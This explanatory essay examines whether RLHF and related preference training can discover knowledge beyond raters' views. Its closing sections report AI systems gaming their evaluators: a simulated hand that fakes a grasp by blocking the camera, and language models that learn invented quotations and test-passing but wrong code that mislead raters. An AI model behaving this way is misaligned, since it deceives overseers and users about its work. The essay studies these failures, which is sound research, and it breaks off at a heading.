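# Whether preference-based fine-tuning can discover information that lies outside existing human preferences

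## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what could lie outside it

Preference-based fine-tuning trains language models on judgements about which of two or more answers is better. A developer first trains a network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues any text plausibly but has no particular tendency to be helpful. People then compare answers the model has produced, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers used on simulated robots and Atari games before they applied it to text.

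Preference-based fine-tuning is guided by what people like, which raises the question of whether it can bring out knowledge, strategies or ideas that the people comparing outputs do not already have or value. The answer depends on how the training works and on what "outside existing preferences" means, because the phrase covers very different situations.

### From comparisons to a reward

In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Nathan Lambert gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Many requests also have no correct answer to check against. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Most readers will have a view that no formula could have supplied.

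*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the method to its base model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model was the *reference model*, the starting point for preference training. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of these answers came from models trained to imitate the sample answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

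Take a single comparison. Someone asks how to cook dried beans so that they come out soft. The model samples two answers: A recommends soaking overnight and then simmering, B recommends simmering without a soak. The rater picks A. To turn many such choices into a score, RLHF normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x,y), and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

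P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 per cent chance. A second network, the *reward model*, usually starts as a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, the reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

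The formula gives probabilities, so it allows for error and disagreement, which are both common. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. In a test that split the contractors into groups, the reward models predicted the choices of people whose data they were trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of the people left out with 70 per cent. But the formula assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unreasonable when the judgements come from many different people, though they use it for most of their analysis.

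In the last stage, the model writes answers to prompts (about 31,000 in OpenAI's case), the reward model scores each answer in place of human raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### What the training step aims at

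If the score were the only aim, training would go badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the highest expected reward belongs to a model that gives the single top-scoring answer every time, and that this holds even when the reward captures perfectly what people want. With an imperfect reward model, the top-scoring text may also be nonsense. RLHF therefore charges the model for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, training seeks the model π that maximises

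E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the answers y come from π itself. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the answers that π gives, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two models agree, and large when π often gives answers that the reference model would hardly ever give. The number β sets the price of departure.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

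π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Combining both terms of the objective under one average gives −β · KL(π ‖ π*) plus the constant β log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* maximizes the objective.

The formula multiplies the probability of each answer the reference model could give by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities. Training therefore reweights what the reference model can already produce. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the result a "reward-tilted reference" and notes that the tilt stays inside the reference model's support, the set of answers to which that model gives nonzero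 probability.

The tilt can be strong. Suppose the reference model gives a particular good answer 1 per cent of the time, and raters prefer it to each of the others in 88 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. The optimal model gives that answer 7 per cent of the time if β is 1, 36 per cent if β is 0.5, and 97 per cent if β is 0.25.

If the same answer starts at a probability of one in a trillion, the formula raises it to about three in a billion with β at 0.25. With β at 0.05, the value that Lambert reports for one open-source training code, the formula raises it to practically 100 per cent. No training run would reach that optimum, because training works by drawing answers from the model and scoring them, and an answer with a probability of one in a trillion will not be drawn in practice. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between defining the target and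 reaching it. The formula that defines the target excludes only answers with a probability of exactly zero, and a language model assigns exactly zero to hardly any answers, so the practical limit is which answers sampling produces.

That limit holds even without the KL penalty. According to Lambert, recent recipes for tool-using models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have dropped it. The formula then no longer describes the optimum, but the model still learns only from answers it produces.

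Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. Training can then fit the language model's probabilities directly to the recorded choices.

AI models now make many of the choices that people used to make. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, writes that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. These models reflect human preferences indirectly, through the principles people write for them and through their own earlier training.

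### Fresh answers and fresh information

A developer can train on a fixed set of comparisons or keep making new ones. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) defines training as *offline* if the reference model produces the answer pairs once, and *online* if the current model periodically produces new pairs to replace the old ones. The choice matters most for answers that the model rarely gives at the start of training. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the optimal model only if the comparisons cover the whole range of possible answers, whereas online reinforcement learning can do so with partial coverage.

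Training is often called "online" when the answers are new but a reward model fitted to old comparisons judges them, so no new human judgement enters. Swamy and colleagues use information theory to argue that such a reward model can lose information from the comparisons but cannot add any, and that sampling from the language model creates none. Yet online training often beats offline training in practice. The explanation for which they find most support is that, for many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than writing one. A network can therefore learn to recognise a good answer more easily than to produce one from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning can then search for answers that the reward model rates highly. This search can be useful without adding information, just as solving a sudoku takes work even though the clues already determine the solution.

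Most of the information in a fine-tuned model comes from pretraining, including the cookbooks, forum threads and food-science articles that discuss beans. The comparisons add far less. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking without ties carries at most about 18.5 bits, and the rankings for all of OpenAI's 33,000 prompts carry at most about 76 kilobytes, roughly the size of a long short story. Those bits matter a lot because they steer the model, but they can't contain much information about cooking.

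The remaining source is an environment, meaning anything that responds to an answer with a result. For example, someone could follow the recipe and measure how soft the beans are. A reward based on what happens after an action is called a *grounded reward*, and it can provide facts that no text contains and no rater believes. A program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem also works without a rater's opinion. Standard preference-based fine-tuning doesn't use such results directly, but it can receive them through raters. If a rater cooks both recipes before choosing, the label reflects the outcome of that experiment.

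### Unrated, unrecognised and unsampled answers

Suppose that once in fifty tries the model replies that very old beans may never soften, and that the cook should check the date on the packet before blaming the method. This is an *unrated* answer, meaning that nobody has judged it yet but raters would prefer it to the standard advice if they saw both. Whether it lies outside their preferences depends partly on whether "preferences" covers only those they have expressed or also those they would express if asked.

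Here, the raters' preference has not been recorded. Lambert stresses that a recorded choice shows only that one answer beat the alternatives shown, all of which may have been poor. The remedy is to ask raters for more judgments, especially of answers from the current model. This is sometimes unnecessary, because the reward model may have learned from other questions that raters like a diagnosis before a cure.

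A different problem arises if salt in the soaking water really does make beans softer, but most raters grew up with the rule that it keeps them hard. They will mark down an answer that recommends salt. Such an answer is *unrecognised*, meaning that it is better but raters do not judge it to be better. Asking more raters with the same belief does harm, because each further label makes the reward model more confident in the same mistake. The raters' judgments have to improve, and the right training, more time, or a chance to test the answer by cooking beans might achieve that.

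Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, class people's difficulty in evaluating hard tasks as a fundamental limit, one that RLHF cannot fully overcome without becoming a different method. They cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, despite having unlimited time. A better answer can lose even when raters have nothing against it. In a hypothetical example from the paper, raters always see that an option of type A is worth 1. They see that type B is worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60 per cent and rate it at 0. A therefore wins most of the comparisons, although B is worth at least four times as much on average. A preference for familiar text, called *typicality bias*, can also lead raters to choose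 the worse answer.

Finally, there may be an even better way to cook beans, using a sequence of temperatures that no cook has ever written down. Raters would recognize its merit immediately, but the model gives it a probability of one in a trillion. This is an *unsampled* answer, one so improbable that training practically never produces it. More raters or wiser ones cannot help, because the answer never reaches them. Finding it requires a wider search, through more random sampling, prompts that steer the model away from its usual answers, a bonus for unusual answers, or answers contributed by people. Whether an answer is unsampled or just unrated depends on how many answers a laboratory can sample. An answer that appears once in a million tries will probably turn up if the laboratory samples many millions, but not if it samples thousands.

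Real cases combine these difficulties. Raters might find the new sequence of temperatures absurd, and then they would reject it even if a wider search found it. Training can also turn one difficulty into another. Casper and colleagues note that features the reward model underrates gradually disappear from the answers, and that the reward model's errors become hard to correct once the language model has stopped producing alternatives. Advice to salt the water might initially appear in one answer in ten. If its reward is two points below that of the other answers, the formula with β at 0.25 reduces it to about one in 27,000, and later raters who knew more about salt would probably never see it.

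## The argument from judging in advance, tested on research ideas

If most raters wrongly believe that salt keeps beans hard, a model trained on their choices will learn the mistake. Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, think that errors of this kind limit the whole method. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges whether a proposed action is good before anyone has seen its results.

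1. Raters judge an answer before they can see its consequences.
2. Training makes an answer more likely when raters judge it better, whatever its consequences would be.
3. Some strategies work better than raters expect.
4. Training therefore does not favour those strategies, and the model does not discover them.

Raters usually judge responses before seeing their consequences, although the method allows them to test the responses first, for example by cooking two recipes before comparing them. For some requests, judging a response and seeing its consequence are almost the same. Someone who reads two poems and says which she enjoyed more is reporting a consequence, because a poem has no later result. The argument applies to advice, plans and proposals, whose value appears only when somebody acts on them.

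Even there, many misjudgements do no harm. Suppose one recipe is worth 10 and its rival 5. Raters who value the better recipe at only 6 will still choose it more often than not. Training goes the wrong way only if the error is large enough to make raters prefer the worse recipe.

The conclusion is also limited to answers whose merit the raters fail to recognise. It does not cover an unrated answer, even if none of the raters could have thought of it. In their main passage, Silver and Sutton write that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", and the strategies above that ceiling are those the rater underappreciates. Later they drop the "usually" and make the less careful claim that agents trained on human feedback "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That does not follow, because many people who can check a proof could never have found it.

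*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a sympathetic reply on a personal blog, gives a more cautious version of the claim, that a system trained only to reproduce human knowledge cannot *reliably* discover what lies beyond it. This version is easier to defend, but it applies better to pretraining and imitation than to preference training, where raters choose among answers they did not write.

Silver and Sutton also argue from history that an agent trained on human reasoning and expert answers might have explained physical events through spirits 5,000 years ago and through Newton's mechanics 300 years ago, and that getting past each stage took experiments. This argument is persuasive where raters share a confident belief, since a rater in 1725 would presumably have marked down an answer that contradicted Newton. It is weaker where raters have no settled view, because they may prefer the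 better answer when they see it.

### People as part of the environment

As a remedy, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which are measured from what happens after an action. People can still provide them. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good provides a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will taste good does not, even if the expert knows far more about baking.

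The distinction between judging in advance and judging by results is not always clear. Silver and Sutton's long list of possible signals includes exam results, energy consumption and "likes", but a like is often a quick reaction to a headline, which is close to prejudgement.

They also see that a single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so they sketch a two-level scheme. A user states a broad aim, such as getting fitter. A neural network combines measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken into one number, and the agent learns by trial and error to raise it. The user occasionally says how satisfied she is, and her feedback adjusts how the network selects and combines the measurements. A small amount of human data could then steer a large amount of learning that needs no human rater.

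This scheme still relies on human preferences. The user no longer has to judge in advance whether an odd-looking exercise plan will work, so the agent could discover a plan that she would have rejected on paper. But she still decides what counts as a good result. If she never comes to value some real improvement in her health, her feedback will eventually tune the reward away from it. Silver and Sutton are therefore less opposed to learning from preferences than their talk of a ceiling suggests, since they object to asking for those preferences before the results are known.

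### One bit per comparison

A separate argument for a ceiling rests on counting bits, as with OpenAI's rankings. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit. A hundred thousand comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12,500 bytes, about the size of a 2,000-word article in plain text.

The real figure is lower because raters err. Two people would agree as often as OpenAI's contractors did, about 73 per cent of the time, if each picked the better answer 84 per cent of the time and their errors were independent. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, a label from such a person carries 1 − H(0.84) bits, where

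H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

is the uncertainty that remains after she has chosen. That comes to about 0.37 bits per label, and 100,000 labels then carry about 4,600 bytes.

Each comparison gives a model at most one bit of information, which tightly limits what it can learn from labels. Suppose a model had no idea how long any variety of bean takes to cook, and each cooking time could be any of 1,024 values. Specifying one value takes ten bits, so the model could learn at most 10,000 cooking times from 100,000 perfect comparisons, even if every comparison were only about cooking times.

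However, a label can select an idea without describing it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a language model produce 4,000 rough research ideas on each of seven topics, which they then narrowed down. The finished proposals averaged nearly 1,200 words. Identifying one idea out of 4,000 takes only twelve bits, so a judge who supplies only that much information can get a long, detailed proposal that she would never have written herself. The calculation limits only the judge's input, and the result also depends on what the model can produce.

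The model can also run short of new ideas. Si and colleagues counted an idea as a repeat if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier idea on a standard measure of text similarity, where identical texts score 1. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas were distinct. Later batches contained fewer and fewer new ideas, although the prompt listed the titles of earlier ones and told the model to avoid them. Judging the ideas, however carefully, could not have added to those 200.

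Counting bits gives no reason to prefer grounded rewards, either. A program that reports only whether an answer passed or failed also supplies at most one bit per answer. Its advantages are that the bit reflects what happened and that the program can supply a great many bits. Silver and Sutton, for example, credit the mathematics system AlphaProof with a hundred million formal proofs.

### Experts judge ideas that nobody has tried

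Research ideas are a good place to measure how often raters misjudge in advance, and in which direction, because a proposal can read very well and then fail. The ideas in the 2024 study came from a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far stronger models have since replaced, so its findings about the model are out of date. Its evidence about expert reviewers is much less dated.

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Each wrote one idea for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, so that someone could later test them with few resources. Each human idea had a model-written counterpart on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin. In a small check, experts did no better than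 chance at telling the human ideas from the model ideas.

Seventy-nine reviewers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 reviews without knowing the source of any proposal. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas averaged 4.84. The model's ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 against 4.55, but that difference was not significant in every statistical test. Scores for feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality did not differ significantly.

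These experts gave higher overall scores to ideas they rated as more novel (a correlation of 0.73) and more exciting (0.85), but their feasibility scores had almost no relation to their overall scores (0.10). Training a model on these reviews would have taught it to sound new and exciting, with little incentive to propose work that could be done.

The study also gives some direct evidence on selection. For a third group of proposals, one of the researchers picked the most promising ideas from the model's pool by hand instead of using the automatic ranking. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the automatic selection. His selection scored 5.34 overall, against 4.85 for the automatic selection and 4.68 for the human ideas, and its lead over the human ideas was statistically significant when each review counted separately. Both selections drew on the same pool, so the gain came from better judgement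 about which ideas to pick.

The scores were noisy, though. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. They agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On a similar measure, reviewers of language-model papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference, agreed 71.9 per cent of the time, but they were judging finished papers with results. A good part of an advance score seems to depend on who reviews the idea.

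The human writers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought up their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. This weakens the comparison between people and the model, but it matters less for whether advance scores predict anything, which Si and colleagues later tested.

### The same ideas after three months of work

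In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study. Each chose preferred topics and then received a random idea within them, without learning whether a person or a model had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out model ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change experimental details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers, also blind to the source, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

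The average scores out of 10, before and after the work, were these:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. After execution, the model's ideas scored lower on all four, but with one data point per idea the differences were not significant, so the study does not establish that the human ideas were better. The model's scores did fall more than the human scores, and that difference was significant on every measure.

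The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Before the experiments, many made their enthusiasm conditional on good results. One wrote that a model's idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another admitted that the outcome was hard to predict and scored the idea assuming it would succeed. After seeing the results, nearly all the reviewers considered how well the method had performed, and they noticed missing baselines and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had raised before. One reviewer observed that a model's idea for making chatbots more empathetic did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

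Poor results can't fully explain the lower scores, because novelty scores fell too, by about a point, and an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. The later reviewers spent 53 minutes on each project, compared with 32 for the earlier ones, and a full paper makes it easier to see what a method shares with older ones. Some of the apparent novelty in the proposals may have come from unfamiliar wording.

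Other explanations are possible. People spent an average of 94 hours carrying out the model's ideas and 113 carrying out the human ones, though reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and code quality. In six projects, all based on model ideas, the researchers replaced a costly evaluation by human participants with an automatic one, which removed part of what had excited reviewers. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions. The sample is small and covers only prompting methods that one person can test in three months. Judging ideas in advance might work better or worse in chemistry or medicine.

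The scores given after execution are still human opinions, but Silver and Sutton accept opinions formed after the event as grounded. By that standard, the study supports their distrust of prejudgement, because experts who judged the model's ideas in advance reached quite different verdicts from experts who had seen the results. It gives much less support to the idea that the problem lies in strategies that raters undervalue, since the main error here was overvaluing proposals that sounded new.

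The two errors have much the same effect on training, because only the difference between two rewards matters. Before execution, the average model idea scored 0.79 points higher overall than the average human idea, and afterwards it scored 0.56 points lower. A reward model fitted to the early scores would have pushed the language model towards the kind of proposal that later scored slightly worse.

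The reviewers very probably missed good ideas too. In most cases the scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and for the excitement of the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Some proposals that reviewers had marked down must therefore have ended up scoring higher than others they had praised. Part of this change is noise, since only two to four people had reviewed each idea beforehand. But some of the model's ideas did turn out well. Si and colleagues present five randomly chosen projects based on model ideas, which scored 2.3, 4.0, 4.5, 4.8 and 5.0 overall after execution, compared with an average of 3.97 for projects based on human ideas.

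The language models that now stand in for many human raters may err in the opposite direction. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that machine-written paper reviews focus too heavily on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. In the 2024 study, the best automatic judge agreed with the human scores 53.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another. A reviewing system built for automated science agreed 43.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. A developer who replaces expert raters with a model might therefore remove the bias towards fashionable-sounding proposals but undervalue originality.

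### Training on what happened later

If advance judgement is this unreliable, the obvious alternative is to train on results, but these are expensive. In the execution study, each participant earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so one outcome cost around $2,660 before computing costs and reviewers' fees, compared with $25 for an advance review. As a compromise, Si and colleagues suggest training a model on past results to predict how well an idea will work, then using its predictions as the reward for training an idea generator.

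Two groups have since built something close to this using citations, which are plentiful and free to collect. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair were matched by field and date, but one had clearly more citations. They trained models to pick the more-cited paper from the two titles and abstracts, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked that paper whichever one it was shown first. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above the 81.6 per cent of the much larger GPT-5.4 Thinking. On papers from 2025, which came after the training data, the trained model reached 83.1 per cent. The improvement also persisted when both papers in a pair had links to the same faculty member, which makes it less likely that the model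 had merely learned to recognise prestigious groups.

The same judge could tell which of two conference submissions had received better review scores 88.5 per cent of the time, up from 76.8 per cent before training. So later citations and reviewers' opinions seem to depend on many of the same qualities, at least when reviewers have a finished paper to read. This reflects mildly well on human judgement, but it also means that training on citations may differ less from ordinary preference training than one might expect.

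Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. For each of 4,000 recent papers, the generator proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three other language models preferred the trained generator's idea to the untrained one's for 81.5 per cent of the test papers. But a generator trained with an ordinary small language model as its judge, without any citation training, won 73 per cent. Since 50 per cent would mean no improvement, most of the gain came from judgement the small model had before citation training. For later papers the two figures were 83 and 70.5 per cent, so the citation data accounts for a somewhat larger share of the gain there.

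Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) argue in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that a judge trained by comparing papers with different aims may just learn which topics are popular. They extracted a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer-science papers, sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, and trained a reward model to predict the class from the goal and the idea. The reward model chose the right class 48 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5, and was at most one class off in about nine cases out of ten. They trained the idea generator on a separate half of the papers to make it harder for the generator to exploit memorised examples.

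The reported "impact rate" is based on comparing each new idea with a published idea for the same goal, taking into account how often later papers cited the published one. The original model scored 30.66 per cent. Fine-tuning it to imitate the ideas in published papers lowered the score to 26.61 per cent, and reinforcement learning with the citation reward then raised it to 51.66 per cent. Imitation taught the model to write like the average published paper, which seems to have been less useful than learning what the better-cited papers had in common, as the reward encouraged. The impact rate is an estimate, since the new ideas have no citations of their own.

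Tong and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work. They relied mainly on language models to rate the ideas and did not test any of them experimentally. This is a serious omission because, in the execution study, the ideas that the 2024 reviewers favoured lost their lead once people had carried them out. The same could happen to the favourites of any panel that reads untested proposals.

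Another problem is that these systems have real outcomes, in the form of citations, only for old papers. When the generator proposes something new, the reward model immediately scores it from the text alone, predicting how the research community will react. This is still judging in advance, although the model has learned from many past outcomes and its prediction may well be better than an expert's guess. For an idea unlike anything in the training data, the model has to extrapolate from what succeeded before. Even the failures in these data are finished papers, since projects that collapse halfway rarely produce one.

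The predictions may also rest on shallow features of the text. *ForeCite* (2025) describes a model trained to predict monthly citation rates. Its ranking of unseen papers correlated with the true ranking at 0.826, a large improvement on earlier systems. Tests suggested that the model relied heavily on titles and abstracts. A generator trained against a predictor like this could learn to write attractive abstracts.

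Citations are a kind of preference, since they record what other researchers found useful enough to mention. A reward built on them can help a model find ideas before individual researchers value them, provided the community eventually does. It gives no credit to an idea that the community keeps ignoring, however sound, and it undervalues work that gains recognition slowly. Kale and colleagues included papers published as late as December 2024 and counted citations in March 2026, so the newest had been out for about fifteen months, and any whose importance took longer to emerge went into the training data with a low label.

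## Raters facing a simulated backflip and questions on long texts

A reward built on citations still depends on what people can recognise, even if they take years to do so. How much they can recognise varies greatly by task. In 2017, people taught a simulated robot a backflip that nobody had shown it, after less than an hour spent judging short video clips. In a 2024 experiment, paid readers with three minutes per question accepted more wrong answers from a model after its training than before.

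### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that a person can recognise but may not be able to demonstrate. One such goal was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People can't demonstrate that movement because they don't have Hopper's body.

The robot began by moving at random, and three processes then ran side by side:

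1. The robot acted in the simulator, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted its behaviour to collect more of the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The program cut clips of one to two seconds from the robot's recent movements and showed them in pairs to a person, who picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. Further training fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model went back to the first process.

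The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula, and a clip's reward was the sum of the rewards of its moments. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, since people make slips even when the difference is obvious. The reward model was a small group of networks whose predictions the program averaged. To avoid wasting the rater's time, the program mostly showed pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

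The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. A two-legged simulated robot learned to run on one leg with 800 comparisons, and an agent in the racing game Enduro learned to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them with about 1,300. The researchers rated these three behaviours themselves.

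The researchers also tested the method on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agents improved substantially on most of the games, but the Q*bert agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. These experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance.

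In two tasks, training on human feedback worked better than training based on the score it was meant to approximate. Contractors rating Enduro tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, while the game's own score gave an agent early in training almost nothing to learn from. On a four-legged robot task, raters were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and their choices trained it better than simulated choices based on the true score.

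This kind of partial credit probably explains how the robot could learn a backflip. Random movement almost never produces a complete one, so there were none in the early samples. But a rater can prefer a clip with slightly more rotation, and training then makes such movements more common, including some that rotate further still. The robot also had no reference model to stay close to. A language model can improve in the same way only if its half-good answers already look better to raters than its poor ones.

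The result counts as discovery in the sense that nobody supplied the movements. Nine hundred comparisons carry at most about 113 bytes, far too little to describe how to drive the robot's joints through a flip. The robot learned this from the simulator, whose physics determined the result of each movement. Nobody wrote this reward by hand either, though somebody could have. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a formula that also produced a backflip, though they considered it less elegant.

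The goal was not new, however. The raters knew what a backflip looks like before they saw the first clip, and they selected movements that resembled one. If the robot had found a useful movement that looked clumsy, they would have had no reason to choose it. Silver and Sutton's objection to judging in advance hardly applies here, because the raters, unlike reviewers of research proposals, could see what happened before they judged it.

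Even so, raters could not always judge a behaviour correctly from a clip. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters could recognise a grasp, but they could not judge depth on a flat screen. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines as depth cues.

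The timing of the comparisons mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the beginning of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it rallied endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent pursued that part in situations the raters had never seen.

### Three minutes for a long passage

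In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied tasks in which raters find it much harder to judge whether a result is good. In the reading task, a language model received a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. Several readers without a time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

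Both language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now long out of date. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, by writing two or three simple tests.

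Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged answers from before and after the reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question, enough time to read perhaps a fifth of the passage at an ordinary reading speed. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

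| | Reading, reward from similar arguments | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the raters had not become careless. After training with the first reward model, readers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

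The answers had changed in ways that defeated the raters' usual checks. The earlier model's arguments for a wrong choice often contradicted themselves, sometimes supporting one option at the start and the other at the end. The later model's arguments were consistent and used invented quotations or statistics that looked authoritative. Wrong programs from the earlier model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, while wrong programs from the later model could pass all of the rater's tests. The later programs were also harder to read, so raters relied even more on their tests. In one example, the later model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program.

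This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right and half are wrong, and that 5 per cent of each come with a polished argument. If raters can check the answers and give right ones two points more than wrong ones, the share of right answers rises from 50 to more than 99.9 per cent, by the formula for the optimal model with β at 0.25. If raters cannot check the answers and give the two extra points to polished ones instead, the share of polished answers rises from 5 to 99 per cent, but half of them are still wrong. Approval therefore rises with no change in correctness, as in the experiment.

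A reward reflects both real quality and the raters' mistakes. While raters can still tell good answers from bad, optimisation mostly improves quality. Once the differences in quality are too subtle for them to notice, the remaining differences in reward come mostly from their mistakes, and further optimisation exploits those mistakes. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Correctness rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled raters far less often.

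### A dispute over the missing passages

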